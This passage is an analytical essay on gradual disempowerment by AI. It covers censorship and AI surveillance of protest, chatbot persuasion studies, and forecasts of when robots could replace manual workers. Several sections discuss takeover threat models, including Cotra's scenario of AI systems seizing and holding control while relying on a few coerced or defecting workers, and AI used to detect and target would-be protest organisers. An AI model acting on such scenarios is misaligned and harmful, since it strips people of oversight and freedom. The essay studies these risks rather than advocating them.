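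Comfort would be a more serious obstacle to collective action than secrecy. Kuran's theory explains how hidden discontent comes out, but people who are well off and like their AI services may have no discontent to hide. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life and with their government than those who could not, apparently because it entertained them. The government still fell, but the finding suggests that a pleasant service can reduce discontent even when the government's opponents provide it.

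La Boétie thought that, over time, habit became the main reason people kept obeying. The first generation submits to force, he wrote, but those who come later "obey without regret" because they have known nothing else. Gradual disempowerment might not need force even at the start. La Boétie also described a pyramid of people who profit from the ruler and help keep everyone else obedient. Shareholders, and citizens who live on payments from AI profits, could fill that role.

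### Censorship and surveillance

China's censors seem to consider collective action more dangerous than criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts criticising the government mostly survived. Censors removed posts about events that might bring people into the streets, even when the posts supported the government. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote posts themselves and found the same pattern. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) objected that some of the surviving criticism answered official requests for comments, and that the censors were less tolerant of other criticism. Even so, the priority given to collective action fits the theory that a government can tolerate widespread discontent as long as each person thinks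 they are alone.

A government can also draw attention away from a subject without deleting anything. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these posts praised the country or changed the subject, often when protest seemed likely, and few argued with critics.

Language models make such work cheaper and more precise. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a model to flag sensitive content. Labour disputes were among its highest priorities. In February 2025 OpenAI had banned accounts whose users were developing a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. Language models can catch jokes and allusions that keyword filters miss, so people would find it harder to signal to each other in code.

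Few researchers have measured how much AI surveillance reduces protest. Protests are more common in good weather, but Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that good weather increased protests less in Chinese localities that had bought more facial-recognition technology. This suggests that the technology deterred people, though local governments that buy cameras may also hire more police, which could explain some of the effect.

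East Germany shows that surveillance can fail. Its state security service, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It knew the leading dissidents by name and had arrested many of them that September. This did not help once the crowd included tens of thousands of people with no record of dissent. An AI system could have watched these people too, and might have detected in August that their thresholds for joining a protest were falling. If it had, the government would have known how many people were ready to march while they were still guessing about each other, and protesters would have lost the surprise that helped them on 25 September and 9 October.

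Surveillance can also provoke the people being watched. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) had volunteers think up ideas while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. More than 30% of those monitored by AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person.

### Persuasion

An institution could also try to talk people out of acting. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss an election with a chatbot that supported one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of earlier campaign advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about 10 points. Hackenburg's experiments in Britain found little benefit from personalised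 messages, but they produced an average shift of 9.4 points, and 15.9 with the most persuasive setup.

The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many people would not do in ordinary life, and their opinions about a candidate may not predict whether they would join a strike. But in the ten-worker example, raising one person's threshold by 1 was enough to stop the strike from spreading. Small average effects could therefore matter a lot if surveillance identified the few people most likely to start a protest and an AI system focused on them. The influence of a single person also helps organisers, who need to find only one person willing to go first.

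### Organisers and public concern

Organisers already use AI. During Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi built a chatbot that explained the bill. The president withdrew the bill after protesters stormed parliament and police killed many of them. The chatbot's contribution is impossible to separate from the other causes, but it gave people a shared account of a long legal text, which helps people notice a change and agree on a demand.

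Gradual change gives people no obvious moment to act together, but a government can also create one by acting suddenly. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Four days later, young people protested in large numbers and police killed at least 19 of them. The prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands then debated on the chat platform Discord and backed a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, who became interim prime minister. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found a milder reaction in China, where a sudden block on Instagram in 2014 led many people to install software to get around censorship. Both cases suggest that an AI-run institution would be less likely to provoke resistance if it took away freedoms slowly, but that a single clumsy decision could still provoke it after years of caution.

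People are also becoming more worried about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In 2026 the worry spread to Hyundai's factories, and CBS News covered it on American television. Jedlička expects this kind of fear to provoke resistance.

This publicity makes people more likely to notice the change, and worried people can learn from a published poll that others are worried too, but not who would act. Answering a pollster requires no sacrifice, so by Lohmann's reasoning it reveals much less than marching in Leipzig did in September 1989, or than giving up 60 hours' pay did in Hyundai's strikes.

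## How soon robots could replace manual workers

Hyundai intends to put humanoid robots to work in Georgia from 2028, which gave its strikers a date to plan around, but most manual workers have no such date. How long they keep any leverage depends on how far physical automation lags behind cognitive automation. Forecasters' estimates of that lag range from a few years to several decades.

### Robots at the end of 2026

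Factories already use many robots, but few of them look like people. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the number in use rose by 9% in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady growth.

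Most of these machines repeat one task in one place, so people still have to do the tasks before and after it. The International Federation of Robotics counts 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in South Korea, about seven times the world average of 152. Yet Hyundai's workers there could still halt production by striking in 2026.

A general-purpose humanoid would threaten more jobs, because it could use tools and buildings designed for people. The federation counted humanoids for the first time in 2026 and found that companies had sold about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use. For the same year, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the highest figure.

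Sales then rose quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). The exact total is uncertain. For the first half of the year, one estimate put worldwide shipments at 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), while a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

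Few of these robots replace a worker. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many buyers were research institutions or companies gathering data to train AI, and that carmakers were testing only single- or double-digit numbers of robots in their plants (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026)). Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, a combined total of about 4,000 robots.

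Selling robots can still be profitable. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, reported a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators slowed a rush of humanoid companies to the market.

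### How well they work

The best results come from narrow tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing, with a 97% success rate on one type of product and fabric. A robot from another company, PIABOT, completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. At Aitu's success rate, that many tasks would have produced about 68 failures, and someone would have had to deal with each one.

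Both figures come from the manufacturers, and one shift without errors is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that averages three errors per shift would still complete about one shift in 20 without any. Manufacturers also publish success rates much more readily than the number of hours their machines run between breakdowns, which a factory manager would need to know before replacing workers. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoid robots in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

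Robots do worse in places they have not seen before. In September 2026, the American company Figure tested its humanoids on jobs such as making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they finished the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A householder might tolerate that failure rate, but an electricity company could not accept anything close to it for work on power lines.

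Specialised machines are further along. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, its driverless taxi company, and in 2020 Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. It may therefore take a long time to develop a machine that can do a driver's job, but much less time for that machine to take many of the driver's customers.

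Warehouse robots mostly move goods to or from people. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That count covers only the 238 suppliers sampled. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025 but still employed about 1.5 million people, and its warehouses needed both robots and people to run.

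### Cotra and Lee on hands and repair

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could do without people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Such a population could survive and keep growing if every human suddenly died, so it would have to mine quartz, make chips, and build and repair power stations. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

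Lee and Cotra differ first over whether hardware or control is the bigger obstacle for robots. Lee thinks that no current robot comes close to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they cannot train a robot on that data. Cotra thinks that control is the bigger obstacle, as it was for driverless cars.

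Figure's test gives Cotra some support. Robots completed only 9% of the household trials when their model was trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour, so most of the improvement to 56% came from better training. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A patient and intelligent controller can evidently do a lot with a crude hand. Factories could also fix tools directly to a robot's arm, and even Lee suggests that people could give machines bigger knobs.

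Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals itself. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying, however clever it is. Lee learned this caution from Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held it back, though he isn't sure.

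He also expects machines simpler than humanoids to do most of the work. A robot fixed to the floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, and an employer can pay a person to do things like bring it boxes of parts. On this view, automation might cover 95–99% of a job and then stop for a long time, with a person doing the rest.

### Scale and tacit knowledge

Lee and Cotra disagree more about when robot production will start to scale up than about how long the scale-up will take. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. If production started at 50,000 a year and doubled annually, the total would reach 100 million in the eleventh year and a billion in the fifteenth, which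 is within Lee's range. Cotra expects the scale-up to start much sooner than Lee does, because she thinks better AI could make existing robot bodies useful. Lee would start counting only when somebody builds a body that lasts.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run every industry. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working, and much of this knowledge is unwritten.

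Cotra replies that chipmakers would profit from training AI on what those specialists do, since chip production already limits the growth of AI. Cotra adds that more capable systems might also learn the job by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. Lee accepts that companies will try, but doubts that replacing the staff would make an existing chip factory run much faster.

Lee said he would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. According to Counterpoint, humanoid sales in nine months of 2026 were more than double those in all of 2025. But Lee also wants to see costs fall and repairs become easier, and robots dancing at trade fairs are little evidence of either. Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast if robotics stagnated or if automation did not spread through the industries that produce AI. She would like someone to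 map those industries and count the people they still need.

### People with cameras and earpieces

AI systems may not have to wait for robots to replace manual workers. Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, wearing head cameras and receiving instructions through earpieces, would come many years before full self-sufficiency. Lee agreed about the timing but did not think a thousand people would be enough.

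Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps thousands of people doing the rest. Lee replied that the remaining work is scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of a task, that person has to be in Chile. He first guessed that such a society would need tens of millions of people, then said it might be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra's guess for the number of people who sustain today's AI is also in the tens of millions.

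Lee's argument is stronger for the near future, because current robots fail so often that more than a few thousand jobs would still need people. But even tens of millions of workers would be a small fraction of humanity, so the refusal Lee hopes for would happen only if nearly everyone able to do the work turned it down, including people with no other income. Chinese delivery riders already take instructions from software, though not yet from an AI-run institution.

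The same figure seems less favourable to an AI-run institution when geography is considered. Such an institution could not replace a crew at a remote Chilean mine with volunteers in Stockholm, and a refusal at the mine might hold up factories on several continents. Scattered work therefore creates chokepoints, even if it makes a general refusal hard to organise.

Cotra worries most about AI systems needing far fewer people, only hundreds or thousands, because they could then get by with a few willing defectors or people they had coerced. Each of those workers would have enormous leverage, but there would be few enough of them for an institution to pay them extravagantly or watch them constantly. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

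Recordings made during this intermediate stage might also shorten it. Cameras that let an AI system guide an electrician would record thousands of hours of electrical work, including some of the tacit knowledge that Lee thinks AI lacks. Figure's results suggest how valuable such recordings can be for training robots. Workers who wanted to keep their leverage would therefore have reason to bargain over who owns the footage as well as pay.

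### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, and leverage could fade long before or after it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three milestones that describe the decline in more detail. Each depends on how much output an industry would lose if nobody could work in it.

An industry reaches adequacy when machines can first keep it going without people, however badly. Farming has not reached this point, because without people its tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and it would produce nothing. An industry reaches parity when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down.

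The two losses in the definition of parity don't have to add up to 100%. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their output without machines and all of it without people. In the worked example with cheap machines, output would fall by about 3% without the manual workers and by about 93% without the machines that do manual work, so that economy is far past parity.

The effect of a general strike also depends on which of these milestones robots have reached. Before adequacy, a complete stoppage shuts the industry down. After adequacy, strikers can still cause enormous losses, but an employer willing to accept them can wait for the strike to end, as the British government did in 1926. By supremacy, a strike would benefit the employer.

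Workers and employers may not know when machines become adequate to run an industry. Cotra points out that nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it, so nobody would find out that they could. Workers might then strike, expecting to halt production, and find that the machines could keep it going. An employer could also overestimate its machines and provoke a strike that they could not cover.

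Cotra applies the milestones to two fields, AI research and AI production, the second of which includes everything from chip factories to power stations. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The milestones in production would follow as AI learned physical skills and companies built enough machines for it to operate. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds to adequacy in production, so most people could have lost their leverage over decisions well before AI reached that point.

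### Ten times the output from the same bodies

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides physical automation into three stages. In the first, people do manual work under AI direction. In the second, robots run factories that build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything. Their numbers might double in days or weeks, a guess based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

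The first stage needs only sensors, instructions and workers willing to follow them, not new robots. Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. More cautious assumptions give a much smaller increase.

| Source of the gain | Forethought | More cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
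| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded down to about 10 | About 3 |

Forethought bases the first gain on studies in which a firm's best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the second on top firms that were about three times as productive as the average firm. But part of the top firms' advantage may come from better equipment, which advice through an earpiece could not provide, or from already employing the best workers, in which case the estimate counts that part twice.

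Doubling the number of manual workers would be harder still. Manual occupations make up about 44% of American jobs, so nearly four-fifths of other workers would have to switch. They would also need vans, tools and building sites to work on. Under the cautious assumption that the number of manual workers grows by a factor of 1.3, about a quarter of other workers would have to switch.

Even a threefold gain in productivity would be very large, and it would come entirely from human workers. Collectively, they could halt an economy far more productive than today's, although each worker would be easier to replace.

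### Robots that build robots

Forethought estimates that once robots can build robots unaided, their number could double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

One way to reach this estimate is to compare the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. Forethought then assumes that better management by AI would make production two to four times as fast, which shortens this to six months to a year.

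That last step has the least evidence, and without it the estimated doubling time stays at two years. Forethought also leaves out labour costs, roughly half the total, because automated factories could run day and night. If robots and their upkeep used up half the value added, the doubling time would be about four years. Much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that cannot be used to build factories.

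The other approach is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The time and expense of building new factories would lengthen this to one or two years, but cheap AI labour would bring it back to about one year.

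Current robots are far less productive than that. If a humanoid worked around the clock but only half as efficiently as a person, its work would be worth $60,000 a year, and it would take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting repairs. A robot that wore out sooner would never pay for itself. Wear like that in Lee's elbow motor therefore matters more to this calculation than the speed of the factory. Forethought is unsure, and ends its appendix with an initial doubling time of "a few years".

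Binder reaches a similar answer using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output and needed no human workers. Output would double in about a year, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. This is more convincing than a calculation for one factory because it includes the steel, electricity and machine tools that the factory would need. But Binder starts with AI that can already do all human cognitive work and assumes it could also operate robots well, which is much of what Lee disputes.

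Even under Binder's assumptions, the transition would start slowly. Today's economy has few of the machines needed to make robots, so total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Meanwhile, investors would compete for construction workers and machinists, and more people might work in factories than before. Those workers would be building the robots that would replace them just when their labor was most needed, and a strike would delay the robots along with everything else.

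Binder does not think that a few tasks only people could do would stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and output could rise twentyfold before labour ran short. This resolves an economist's worry about growth but is less relevant to workers' leverage, because the people doing the remaining task could still stop production if they all refused to work, though many others could potentially replace them.

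### What a short or a long gap would change

These forecasts imply very different gaps. If Cotra is right about both research and production, AI might be able to maintain itself about five years after it can do research better without people. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but his median for self-sufficiency is 50 years, a gap of about 40 years. Bara's economic model gave a gap of about 80 years if computing power grows slowly and 11 if it grows fast.

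The gap could be shorter than any of these for a particular group of workers. Dockers lose their leverage when machines can run the port, even if machines still can't replace electricians. Driving and warehouse work will probably be automated before repairs in old buildings, so the workers with the most power to stop an economy might lose that power before others do.

A short gap leaves workers little time to discover that they have leverage, agree on a demand and act. It may also make employers generous with money. Suppose a strike would cost a company 10, and the raise its workers want would cost 2 a year until robots replace them. If robots are three years away, the raise costs 6 and the company should pay it. If they are 15 years away, it costs 30, and the company may prefer to fight. Real unions can strike more than once, but the example shows why a company might readily grant a raise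 that will soon lapse and still refuse a permanent veto over robots, which Hyundai's workers did not win even though they won more money.

Workers who expect robots to replace them therefore have a reason to bargain early for benefits that will outlast their jobs. Company shares or a legal right to a public income would be worth more than a higher wage, although a government that no longer needed anyone's work could repeal that right. American dockworkers instead chose a ban on full automation, which expires in 2030.

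A long gap before robots can replace manual workers gives people time to organise, but it also gives institutions time to adapt to their dependence on human labour. They could divide jobs into simpler tasks, train replacements, stockpile goods, and change the law on strikes. After 30 years, most workers would never have had a human manager, and might obey out of the habit that La Boétie described. The arrival of robots might then make little political difference.

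Governments could try to lengthen the gap by restricting robots or by reserving work such as power-station maintenance for people. Cotra notes that AI that could run everything would still not be self-sufficient if nobody had put it in charge of the machinery. But she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and Binder expects any country that holds back to fall behind those that don't. A restriction would probably last longest in essential work done on a small scale, where keeping people costs little.

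Expectations of automation could also weaken workers before any robot arrives. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice. If employers and school-leavers expect robots to do the job in six years, few will think the training worthwhile, even if the forecast is wrong. Qualified electricians would become scarcer and could demand higher pay, which would make a robot electrician a better investment. Governments would also have less reason to spend money on educating the next generation.
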